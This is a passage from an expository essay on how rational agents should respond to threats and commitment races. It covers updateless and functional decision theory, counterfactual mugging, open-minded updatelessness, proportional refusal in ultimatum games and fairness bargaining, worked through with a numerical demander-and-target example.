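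Gauthier also claimed that people who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to intend it. Parfit accepted that this might often be true, and that such people might have to use drugs or hypnosis to form the intention, whereas people who thought retaliation rational might simply be able to decide on it. But people would first have to be convinced that a pointless and suicidal act was rational, and it is hard to believe something just because the belief would be useful. So an agent that hopes to manage without a commitment device may still need one to make itself believe that retaliation is rational.

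### Choosing as if one moved first

Resolve deters a demander only if the demander takes it into account. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, a commentary on a paper by McClennen, Gibbard (1992) discussed a rule that ignores this condition, under which a player judges each strategy by how well things would go if the other player had foreseen it and made the best reply. In Chicken, a driver who follows the rule goes straight, because the best reply to that is to swerve. If both drivers follow it, they crash. McClennen had argued that the usual assumptions of game theory lead to this rule and are therefore discredited. Gibbard denied that they lead to it, but agreed that the rule is defective, because each player acts as if he were choosing first when he isn't.

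Gibbard traced the mistake to confusing two statements that sound alike. Suppose a driver is sure that both drivers are rational and that the other has worked out what a rational driver does. He can accept that if he is going to drive straight on, the other expects it. It does not follow that if he were to drive straight on, the other would have expected it. Gibbard compared this to a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and must mark the correct total on a form to collect them. He knows he is good at arithmetic, so he can say that if he is going to mark $130, then $130 is the right answer, but he can't make it the right answer by marking it.

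In the running example, the defective rule leads the target to resolve to refuse and the demander to commit. They end up as badly off as if each had made a deposit without the other seeing it. Gibbard's warning concerns agents that assume an influence they don't have. It applies less when the demander studies the target before deciding, because the target's disposition then does affect whether the demander makes the threat.

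### Ruin or one dollar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if the theory recommended one act or another in its situation. If a blackmailer can predict what the theory recommends, a recommendation to refuse makes blackmail less likely. The agent may therefore refuse even after the demand has arrived, without having vowed to refuse or bound itself beforehand. This resembles updateless choice, in which an agent acts on the policy that looks best given its prior beliefs.

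Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thought this conclusion insane. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, but not infallible. You are certain this will never happen again, so refusing would not protect you later. Schwarz thought you should obviously pay. People who refuse may seldom receive such demands, but you have received one, and you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises.

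A commenter replied that if the blackmailer never made mistakes, someone who was going to refuse would never receive the demand, so the case in which refusal brings ruin could not arise. If the blackmailer did make mistakes, refusers would still receive fewer demands and come out ahead. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He agreed that, on average across a population, selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better than those who consider only what their acts will cause. But he thought a better test was how well a theory does in a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them.

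Another defender, whom a later commenter quoted, argued that you can't assume you are the real victim. You might be the hypothetical version of yourself whose answer settles whether the blackmail happens. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He could see what the defender probably meant, but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

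Refusers do not always do better on average, even if that is the right test. Suppose that ruin would cost you a million dollars and that everyone willing to pay receives a demand for $1. Refusers then do better on average only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of them.

Schwarz also described a way to refuse blackmail without a new theory of rationality. Someone with a strong sense of pride might rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, so refusing is his best choice even after the demand. In the running example, the target's dislike of giving in would have to outweigh the 90 it saves by paying. It would then need no deposit and no special belief about rationality, though the demander would still have to know about its pride before committing. Similarly, a demander that values revenge at more than the 40 it would lose will carry out its threat without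 a deposit. When these two meet, the target refuses and the demander does the harm, although neither has bound itself to anything.

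## Updateless choice: a refusal policy without a starting date

A deposit, a vow and a strong sense of pride all have to be in place before the demand arrives. Yudkowsky and Samin think a target does not need any of them, because it can act today in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to yesterday, had it thought about the matter.

Samin argues in a post that an agent should choose the same way whether or not the other player commits before the agent has decided anything. An agent can use information where that helps and ignore it where it doesn't, regardless of when it arrived. In the discussion, Samin mentioned a puzzle of Parfit's in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the driver can tell that the man will pay him once they reach town. The man can just pay when he gets to town, without first changing his character in the desert, and a driver who is good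 at judging people will have seen that he would.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post compared this to travelling back in logical time. When a threat arrives, the agent asks what it would have committed itself to if it had foreseen such a threat with the intelligence it has now, and then does that. It doesn't need to make a long list of commitments early on, when it knows little. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents the same recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, in the hope that people who find them absurd will accept them more easily. On this reading, Schwarz's blackmail victim refuses to pay the $1 out of loyalty to an earlier self, who wanted to be the kind of person that blackmailers leave alone. The idea is close to resolute choice, but it includes a procedure for working out which resolution to keep. The target doesn't have to fix its policy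 by any particular time, though demanders must still be able to tell how it will respond.

### The procedure

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave the first version of what is now called updateless decision theory. Dai imagines an agent that is a program and knows its own source code. Its input represents everything it has seen and remembers, and its output is its decision. That output has consequences wherever the program runs. If a predictor runs a copy of the program to see what it would do, the copy returns the same output, and so does any other logically equivalent program. The agent picks the output whose consequences, taken together, are best. It weighs possible worlds by the probabilities it started with, even worlds that its input rules out, which an agent that updates on evidence would discard.

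In this first version the agent chose an output only for the input it had actually received. Dai soon revised the theory so that the agent chooses a complete policy, a mapping that gives an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule compactly. For each mapping *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where the sum runs over every way *E* that events could go, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* on the supposition that the agent implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how much the agent values *E*. It finds the mapping with the highest total and then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it has received. The calculation does not depend on the input. The agent could do it before anything has happened or after the demand has arrived, and would get the same answer. This is the sense in which the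 policy needs no starting date.

Dai's main illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had introduced five months earlier, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

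Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where Dai posted, notes that agents following either of the two most common decision theories will refuse at this point, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. The updateless agent pays. This is worthwhile even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as a policy of paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

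Refusing a threat has the same structure. The target accepts a loss in its current situation in order to do better in situations where a demander foresees the refusal and makes no threat.

### Demanders that would threaten anyone

Whether this is worthwhile in the running example depends on how many demanders can be deterred. Suppose a share *r* of them will commit and make the demand whatever the target's policy is. The rest work out the target's policy first and commit only if they expect to gain from it.

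| Target's policy | Loss to a demander bound regardless | Loss to an adapting demander | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always refuse | 100 | 0 | 100*r* |

Refusing is the better policy when *r* is below 10 per cent. The threshold is the size of the demand divided by the size of the harm, so a threatened harm of 1,000 would lower it to 1 per cent. (The procedure also allows policies of refusing only part of the time, which can do better than either of these.)

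If *r* is 5 per cent, a target that always pays will receive demands from all 100 demanders and lose 1,000, while one that always refuses will receive only five demands and lose 500. The refuser knows those five demanders are bound, because nobody else would threaten a refuser, and it could save 90 each time by paying. But if it would pay for that reason when a demand arrives, the other 95 will find out and make demands too.

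Macé, Clifton and Kollin reach the same threshold in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), using a game of Chicken. Alice faces a predictor who moves first and normally goes straight only if he predicts that she will then swerve. But he may be a "crazy" type, who goes straight whatever she would do. Alice loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing, so always going straight is her best policy only if she thinks the chance of a crazy predictor is below one in ten.

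The target's deposit had to meet the same standard, because a demander that doesn't see it in time acts just like one that is bound regardless. With updateless choice, the target doesn't need to make a deposit before some unknown date, but it can deter only the demanders that a deposit could.

Refusing also costs more if adapting demanders sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. If *r* is 5 per cent and they do so one time in twenty, refusing costs 9.75 on average, only slightly less than paying.

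The share *r* also depends on what demanders expected when they bound themselves. Suppose 30 in every 100 have already made their deposits when the target considers its policy. If 25 of them did so because they had studied this target and forecast that it would pay, they would not have made deposits had its policy been to refuse. Only the other five belong in *r*, and refusing costs 5 on average. A target that only counted deposits would put the cost at 30 and pay. But if those 25 relied on a general opinion of targets and never studied this one, all 30 belong in *r*, and paying is the better policy.

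Dai's procedure increases the number of demanders that count as adapting. If many targets run logically equivalent programs, a demander that has studied one of them has in effect studied them all, and the target can treat its own choice as settling how the whole group behaves. It has no such influence over a demander whose opinion of targets comes from meeting agents that reason quite differently. So two targets facing the same row of deposits can reasonably disagree about whether to refuse, because they disagree about why the deposits are there. (Demanders can reason about targets in the same way, which makes *r* harder still to estimate.)

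### The date comes back as a prior

The target has to estimate *r* from its prior, and the prior has to include some facts and leave out others. Kokotajlo raised this difficulty with the commenter who had spoken of travelling back in logical time. The agent is supposed to ask what it would have committed to before the threat if it had had its present intelligence, but that includes much that it has learned since, perhaps even that threats of this kind are likely. If it keeps too much of this knowledge, it will foresee the threat, see that it would lose less by paying, and commit itself to paying, so others will bully it. If it keeps too little, it will too often make commitments that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo had heard of various ways to decide what to keep, and as far as he could remember, each kept either too much or too little.

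Suppose the target's prior dates from Sunday, when it thought that 2 per cent of demanders were bound regardless of what the target does. The demander makes its deposit on Monday and the demand arrives on Tuesday. Refusing is the better policy under the Sunday prior, so the target refuses. But if the prior also includes the fact that this particular demander is now bound whatever the target does, then the target pays. A demander that can get its commitment into the target's prior therefore collects the 10, just as it did from a target that chose a best response on Tuesday.

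An early prior protects the target from this but may be badly wrong. If 30 per cent of demanders are bound regardless, a target that refuses because of its Sunday estimate will lose 30 on average, while one that pays would lose 10. It will keep refusing however many threats are carried out, unless the policy it chose on Sunday allowed it to change course.

Macé and colleagues call the standpoint from which an agent decides to go updateless "time 0". For an agent that was not always updateless, this is an actual date. Suppose the demander studied the target on Monday, correctly predicted that it would pay, and made its deposit. If the target adopts updateless choice on Tuesday, it gains nothing by refusing. Unless the demander foresaw the change, its prediction doesn't depend on the target's new way of choosing.

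Kokotajlo wrote that going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once, so the pressure to commit early applies to it too. He once resolved to be updateless and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it, though he admitted he had no clear example of the harm it would have done.

An agent may not be able to avoid choosing a date by starting with a very broad prior, which gives some weight to almost every possibility, and a policy that specifies how to react to whatever it learns. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory), Abram Demski (2024) argues that agents need broad priors in order to learn, but that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably not learn. He imagines a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave on Earth like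 an agent that updates. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth to please the lizards, even when it is plainly on Earth.

Much smaller probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose the target's prior gives a 1 per cent chance to a world whose inhabitants would pay 20,000 to anyone whose policy is to meet every demand. The target then expects to gain 200 from having that policy. Refusing a single demand for 10 would save it at most 10, so it pays. Evidence that the other world doesn't exist makes no difference, because the target never reduces the weight it gives to that world.

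Demski also describes a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. The first payments may seem sensible, but by the hundredth week the agent may feel foolish for paying so much for a world that never came about. The updateless agent keeps paying forever because, judged from its prior, one payment and an endless series are the same kind of bargain.

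### Thinking as a way of learning

A target can also learn about demanders by reasoning alone. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even equal weight, and wants to be an agent that pays. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that one of the two cases was never possible, and the reason for paying seems to be gone. But the agent can't avoid mathematics, because it needs it for nearly everything else it wants to do.

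A demander's behavior may likewise be a fact about a program, which a target could work out by reasoning. A target that thinks hard about that program, or even about the incentives demanders face in general, may conclude that this demander will be bound. If it hasn't fixed its policy by then, it has a reason to pay. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know every such fact from the start, so it could never choose a policy in ignorance of them. A limited reasoner starts without knowing them, but it has to decide how long to think before it settles on a policy. If it thinks for only a second, its estimate of *r* may be absurd, but if it thinks for a year, it may have worked out exactly the facts it would have been better off not taking into account.

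Dai's post left this problem open. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for facts the agent has not worked out, but did not explain how it would work.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, made a more definite proposal using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses those early probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the inductor's later results. Demski showed that this handles several problems that seem to require updateless reasoning, but did not think it offered much of the insight expected from a real solution. The early probabilities are chaotic if the inductor stops too soon, and if it runs too long they include knowledge that the agent should not use when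 choosing a policy. Demski asked whether there was a principled way to choose a stopping time between these extremes.

Soto argues that an agent loses the advantage of choosing in ignorance if it learns everything first and then decides which parts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, it is just an updateless choice from the earlier prior.

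A commenter on Soto's post doubted that updateless agents could race to commit first. The commenter argued that an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither side decides first, however long the calculation takes. Soto agreed that there is already a fact about what each program will do, but replied that neither agent knows that fact while it is still reasoning. Each may believe that its own choice, or even its next line of thought, makes some response by the other more likely, and that belief gives it a reason to commit before thinking further.

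Soto thinks it highly likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, but he worries about agents that notice the race early, while they still hold wild beliefs about how others behave. He also doesn't think an agent would ever know enough to fix its prior for good, because the other agents it has to deal with become more complex as its own understanding of bargaining grows.

Dai took a similar view of the theory's prospects in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and wrote that everyone else who tried seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky replied that he also saw a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and that he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

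### Whether an updateless agent avoids information

Soto described an updateless agent as scared to learn anything beyond its prior. Yudkowsky objected that he did not recognise this as updatelessness. To him, learning just means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. An agent that does this has no reason to fear new information, he argued, because learning it won't make the agent abandon its past self's preferred policy. It should never need to stay ignorant of anything, unless some perverse agent is willing to accept a loss to punish it specifically for learning.

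Dai's original post supports this. In one of its examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and then it sees the ball. The best policy, judged before the first draw, is to give the share of red balls still in the urn, which is what an agent that updated would do. An updateless target can similarly read every message it receives. It differs from other targets only in that it responds to each message according to a policy chosen from the prior.

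Soto accepted the correction and said he had exaggerated in places for illustration, but he thought the problem remained. The agent has to decide in advance whether its actions should depend on a given piece of information. If they do, it can respond correctly in some situations, but others may exploit it. He saw no rule for making this decision that does not itself depend on the agent's beliefs.

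Extending the running example shows this. Suppose the target's prior gives equal weight to *r* being 2 per cent and 14 per cent. Always refusing then costs 8 on average, and always paying costs 10. If the target can first observe how common bound demanders are, it can refuse in the first case and pay in the second, which reduces the average cost to 6. But if demanders can fake the evidence, so that a world with few bound demanders looks like one with many, a target that relies on the evidence will always pay, at a cost of 10. Relying on the evidence is therefore better than always refusing only if the target thinks the chance of such fakery is below one half. Two targets that put this chance at 40 and 60 per cent will adopt different policies, although both have followed the procedure correctly and neither has refused to look at anything.

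Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the objection that updateless agents must avoid learning the facts, but it does not settle which policy they will choose. Soto added that agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash, much as agents with different ideas of fairness do. He knew of no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would mostly converge on beliefs that let them coordinate.

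### Open-minded updatelessness

Some priors are faulty because they leave out a possibility. Macé and colleagues worried that early AI systems might make lasting commitments before they had thought of the relevant possibilities, such as the other side having an unfamiliar idea of fairness. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of something new. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at time 0 if it had known of the new possibility, and from then on follows the policy that looks best from that prior.

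Suppose the target has never considered that a demander might be bound regardless. Its prior effectively sets *r* at zero, so it plans to refuse. Then it receives a demand, which it had thought could not happen to a refuser. Its response depends on how it treats the surprise and on what its estimate of *r* should have been.

| Type of target | What it makes of the demand | If *r* should have been 5% | If *r* should have been 20% |
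|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Evidence that this demander is bound | Pays | Pays |
| Closed-minded | Nothing, so it keeps to its plan | Refuses | Refuses |
| Open-minded | A reminder of a possibility it had missed | Refuses | Pays |

The open-minded target uses the demand only to correct the omission, not as evidence about the demander it faces. It then compares the two policies as it would have done at the start. This lets it avoid a serious mistake without giving in to every committed demander.

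But an opponent can also exploit open-mindedness. In the game of Chicken described by Macé and colleagues, Alice does not think of the crazy type until she sees the predictor go straight. If she would then judge such predictors common enough to make swerving worthwhile, a normal predictor, who would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice, can go straight just to put the idea into her head. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both immune to this kind of exploitation and optimal from the corrected prior. An agent can make itself immune by refusing to revise its policy whenever revision would make it exploitable, but then it will crash into the crazy predictors it has just learned about. Macé and colleagues prefer the rule that is optimal from the corrected prior, and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

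Macé and colleagues' proposal assumes a theory of which prior the agent should have had. If Alice gives equal weight to each type of predictor she can think of, she assigns the crazy type a probability of one half as soon as she becomes aware of it, and she swerves. A target that reasoned this way would give in to almost any demander that surprised it. Macé and colleagues suggest it would be more realistic to consider what processes produce such opponents, and how often. They leave logical uncertainty for later work. They also allow that an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, for example because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate and is therefore a more effective commitment. The agent would then have to decide when to stop revising.

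Demski would let the agent revise its prior more freely. He argues that we don't know exactly which prior we would endorse, so we should keep changing it as we find out. Commenting on his post, one of the proposal's authors wrote that they had also meant to include revision through reflection on how to set priors. Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection, which is that an agent that updates will wish it hadn't updated, and so has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either, and that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. In his view, a reason that comes only from the prior is not necessarily a good one.

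In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned this into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, a standard solution to bargaining problems. No hypothesis can do worse than it would under the fallback, so the agent can't sacrifice the actual world for an imaginary one, the way it did for the lizards.

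This protection would also prevent the target from refusing. Suppose the demander adapts under one hypothesis and is bound regardless under another. Under the fallback, the target pays and loses 10 in both cases. A policy of refusing would improve the outcome by 10 if the demander adapts but worsen it by 90 if the demander is bound. That possible loss would block the change, however unlikely the second hypothesis was, and the target would go on paying. Demski noticed the same obstacle with counterfactual mugging in his 2024 post, because the branch that hands over the money gets nothing in return. He suggested that the payment might be part of a larger bargain between hypotheses, but did not work this out. Another problem arises when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. No change can then benefit both, so the rule gives no reason to prefer even a change that benefits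 others and leaves those two unaffected.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another commenter on Soto's post proposed a simpler compromise, in which the agent would update on what it works out by reasoning but not on what it observes. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it could take as long as it liked to choose its policy, and commitment races would end reasonably. The agent would still pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, but not in the version that uses a digit of π. The commenter doubted that cases like the π version were common enough to matter.

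In the running example, a target of this kind could still refuse after seeing the demander's deposit, because it learns of the deposit by observation. But the target may have long known the demander's program and only now deduce that the program always carries out its threats and does not depend on the target's policy. In that case, it accepts the conclusion and pays. The compromise therefore favours demanders whose commitments a target can deduce, and a demander could exploit this by running a simple program that everyone knows.

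Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between facts of reasoning and facts of observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, but he was willing to assume for the sake of argument that all the agents that matter would draw it in the same place. He worried more that other agents might not follow the same rule. He would give up the advantage of committing before thinking things through if he could rely on everyone else to do the same. But he did not think this very likely, since agents may start with quite different priors and make some commitments before their beliefs converge.

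The commenter accepted that the rule would lose something in some cases, and suggested that the agent could make up for this with an ordinary commitment when it saw such a case coming. Soto answered that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so it might easily make a bad commitment.

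## Refusing only part of the time

A target can choose at random whether to give in to a threat. Under proportional refusal, it accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demand is not worth making. It still gives in often enough to avoid most of the harm that refusing would bring.

Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, suggested that a responder who thinks $5 each is fair should refuse unfair offers part of the time. The responder always accepts $5 or more. If the proposer wants to keep more than $5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5 divided by the amount the proposer would keep. That fraction is 5/6 for a demand of $6 and 5/9 for a demand of $9. If the responder accepted with exactly that probability, the proposer would average $5 from any demand above $5. Yudkowsky raised the fraction to the power 1.01 to make unfair demands slightly worse for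 the proposer than fair ones.

| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A responder that refused all unfair offers would get nothing in the last three rows. A commenter on Samin's post suggested a simpler rule, which accepts $4 out of $10 with 40 per cent probability, $1 with 10 per cent, and so on. The proposer again does best by offering half. Samin agreed that this works, but pointed out that it rejects many more offers.

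The proposer can't get around the rule by committing early, because the chance of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand. A proposer that bound itself last year to keep $6 averages the same $4.99 as one that decides today. Yudkowsky gave this answer to Kokotajlo, and he expects races to commit only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed.

Samin applies the rule to Chicken. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2, which Samin takes as the fair result. Suppose one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability *p*. The committed driver then averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 if *p* is below about 97 per cent. So the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time. That driver loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 for always swerving and 100 for never swerving.

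In the running example, the fair outcome is that nobody makes a threat and both sides get 0. If the target pays with probability *p*, a demander that carries out its threats averages 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 80 per cent. A target that pays just under 80 per cent of the time therefore deters every demander that adapts to its policy. If the demander is committed to threatening whatever the target's policy is, the target loses 10 about four times in five and 100 about one time in five, or 28 on average.

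| Policy | Average loss to a demander bound regardless | Average loss if 5% of demanders are bound regardless | Beats always paying if the bound share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 | – |
| Always refuse | 100 | 5 | 10% |
| Pay just under 80% of the time | 28 | 1.4 | about 36% |

The target also loses less from mistakes. In the earlier case where 5 per cent of demanders are bound regardless and the rest misread the target one time in twenty, the target loses about 2.7 on average with proportional refusal instead of 9.75. A very large threatened harm is still a problem. If the harm were 1,000, the target would lose 208 on average to a bound demander, and proportional refusal would beat always paying only if fewer than about 5 per cent of demanders were bound.

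The target must also stick to the result of its random draw. When the draw comes up "refuse", the target could still save 90 by paying, so it needs the same resolve or binding mechanism as a target that always refuses, though less often. Others also have to know the odds. One commenter on Samin's post wondered how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of gambling with lives, and suggested that a public record of past responses might serve instead.

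### What the target has to know

The 80 per cent figure depends only on the demander's payoffs. If the demander lost only 2 instead of 40 by carrying out the threat, the target could pay no more than one time in six, and would lose 85 on average against a bound demander. When the demander loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat, proportional refusal is hardly different from flat refusal.

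Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the demander's payoffs never to give in. A target with some information can pay some of the time, with a probability low enough to make threats unprofitable whatever the demander's true payoffs are. If it knows only that the demander would lose between 20 and 40 by carrying out the threat, it should pay less than two-thirds of the time, and would lose about 40 on average against a bound demander. If it instead assumed a loss of 40 and paid 79 per cent of the time, a demander whose true loss was 20 would make an average profit of 3.7 on each threat. A demander therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out its threat would hurt it.

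The right probability also depends on other targets if demanders can't tell targets apart. In Yudkowsky's example, a responder accepts $3 with a probability of 70 per cent, so the proposer averages $4.90. Suppose some other responders accept $3 with a probability of 90 per cent, which gives the proposer an average of $6.30. If they make up more than one in fourteen responders, the proposer does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. In the running example, if half of all targets always pay, the others have to pay less than 60 per cent of the time to make threats unprofitable. If more than four in five always pay, threats are profitable even if all the others always refuse.

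Yudkowsky thinks this might explain why people in experiments refuse low offers more often than his formula recommends. In one set of results for splitting $10, responders accepted offers of $4 in 79 per cent of cases, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. Proposers who offered $3 therefore earned only $3.15 on average.

### Rocks and agents that imitate them

Yudkowsky remarks that it makes no sense to refuse a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. Refusing it will not make it yield more next year. But someone making a demand can gain by passing for something natural that refusal won't change, as with the rolling boulders.

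*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* turns this into an argument that no way of deciding is best in every situation. (LDT is logical decision theory, a family that includes updateless and functional decision theory.) Two players each name a whole number of dollars and get what they named if the total is at most $10, or nothing if it is more. One player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. If an agent always asks for $1 against the rock, the rock gets $9, while a copy of the agent in the rock's place could average at most $5. If the agent sometimes asks for more, it averages less than $1 against the rock, and a simpler agent that always asks for $1 does better.

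Nobody can exploit this by deciding to become a $9 rock, because the other player may refuse a rock that somebody made for the purpose. If somebody put the rock there, that person is the real opponent. Only a natural rock is certain to get $9. Commenters added that under proportional refusal, a manufactured rock would get slightly under $5 on average, and that a natural rock gains nothing by winning, since it doesn't want anything.

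This is a good answer when the target knows where the rock came from. People do seem to consider origins. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which responders were far more willing to accept $2 when they knew the rules did not let the proposer offer more. But the same willingness gives a proposer a reason to arrange such a rule for itself. A commenter on Samin's post described companies that do something similar by assigning complaints to staff who have no authority to discuss terms.

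The target can deter disguised threats without detecting all of them. Suppose it always pays when a threat seems to come from something that was never an agent making a choice, and always refuses when it detects a disguise. A disguised demander gains 10 if it goes undetected and loses 40 if it is caught, so the disguise stops being worthwhile once the target catches more than one in five. A target that never catches any has to treat natural and manufactured threats alike. It then loses 28 on average to each natural threat, although paying would have cost only 10, and refusing does not make natural threats rarer.

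Samin's post recommends treating a stone with a threat written on it like any other threatener. The later exemption for natural boulders is sensible, but it makes the target's response depend on more than the demand itself. A demander can then gain by committing early if it can hide that it chose to do so.

### Where the fair share comes from

Yudkowsky argued for the rule informally and wrote that nobody had derived a solution from scratch in any plausible system. When a commenter asked Samin whether anyone could derive these results mathematically from logical decision theory, another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem about a year earlier. Dai also did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory.

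Part of the rule is easy to derive. Dai's updateless procedure leads the target to pay just under 80 per cent of the time if less than about 36 per cent of demanders are bound regardless of its policy. This assumes that the target knows the bound share and knows that the other demanders will respond to its policy in whatever way is best for them. Real demanders may not respond that way.

The same procedure does not produce the $5 in the ultimatum game. An updateless responder that expects the proposer to adapt to its policy will hold out for $9, as a visibly committed one would. If both players reason this way, they are back in the race to commit first. Yudkowsky avoids this by starting from a fair division, such as one based on the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution. If each side refuses in proportion to how far a demand exceeds its own idea of a fair share, nobody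 gains by claiming more than the others think fair. This makes a shared standard stable but does not determine which standard the players should adopt.

A demander may believe that the target owes it the 10, and will then think that the target is the one being unfair. This can happen even though a threat seems to have an obvious baseline, which is what would have happened without the threat.

Players can therefore lose money when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Flat refusal is the worst policy for this, since two players who put the fair share at $5 and $4.99 could end up with nothing. Proportional refusal almost always saves that deal, but it saves fewer deals when the gap is wide. Suppose the proposer and the responder each sincerely think they deserve $6 out of $10. The proposer asks for $6, which the responder thinks is $2 too much. The responder accepts just under two-thirds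 of the time, so on average they get about $6.67 between them, though neither was trying to exploit the other.

A commenter on Samin's post asked whether an agent that is often refused should revise its idea of fairness. Revising it may let others exploit the agent by refusing more, but the commenter feared that in complicated real bargains, not revising it could lead to losses almost as bad as if nobody ever gave in. Samin thought an agent dealing with strangers probably shouldn't revise its standard, and certainly not towards anything lopsided.

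### Stepping down together

An earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), handles such disagreements without using chance. Two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first agent 11. If the first agent accepted that, it would reward others for having ideas of fairness that favor themselves. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second agent, which leaves both with more than 8, because the second agent still gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first agent's split.

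Each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it thinks fair and getting worse for both sides at each step. One side's list might be (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number in each pair is its own payoff. If the two sides' ideas of fairness are not too far apart, they should find an outcome both can accept before negotiations break down. Later versions use chance because it can create such intermediate outcomes even when the parties have only two options, as in Chicken.

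*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version and proves that, under certain conditions on what the players consider fair, an outcome acceptable to all of them exists. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that the other's payoff fall by a further 0.1 for every unit its own falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, nearly a quarter less than full cooperation would have given them, because their standards were slightly greedy.

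Stuart Armstrong had already proved that some loss is unavoidable, because no bargaining rule can always reach an efficient outcome without sometimes giving someone a reason to lie about their preferences. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the comments on the 2013 post, he proposed reducing the loss by giving each side exactly what the other thinks it deserves. In the example above, the first agent would get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But an agent's claim would then affect only the other side's payoff, so it could cut the other's share for no reason, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky added that if even a few agents accept exploitative terms, everyone has a reason to shift their standards to take advantage of those agents, unless they would lose something by doing so.

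*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* includes a penalty for the same reason. Two agents have each committed to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus an extra penalty of half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 per cent each. Without this extra penalty, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk, because it would keep 49 per cent if the other side resisted and get 70 if the other side asked for only 30.

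### A demander that stays out

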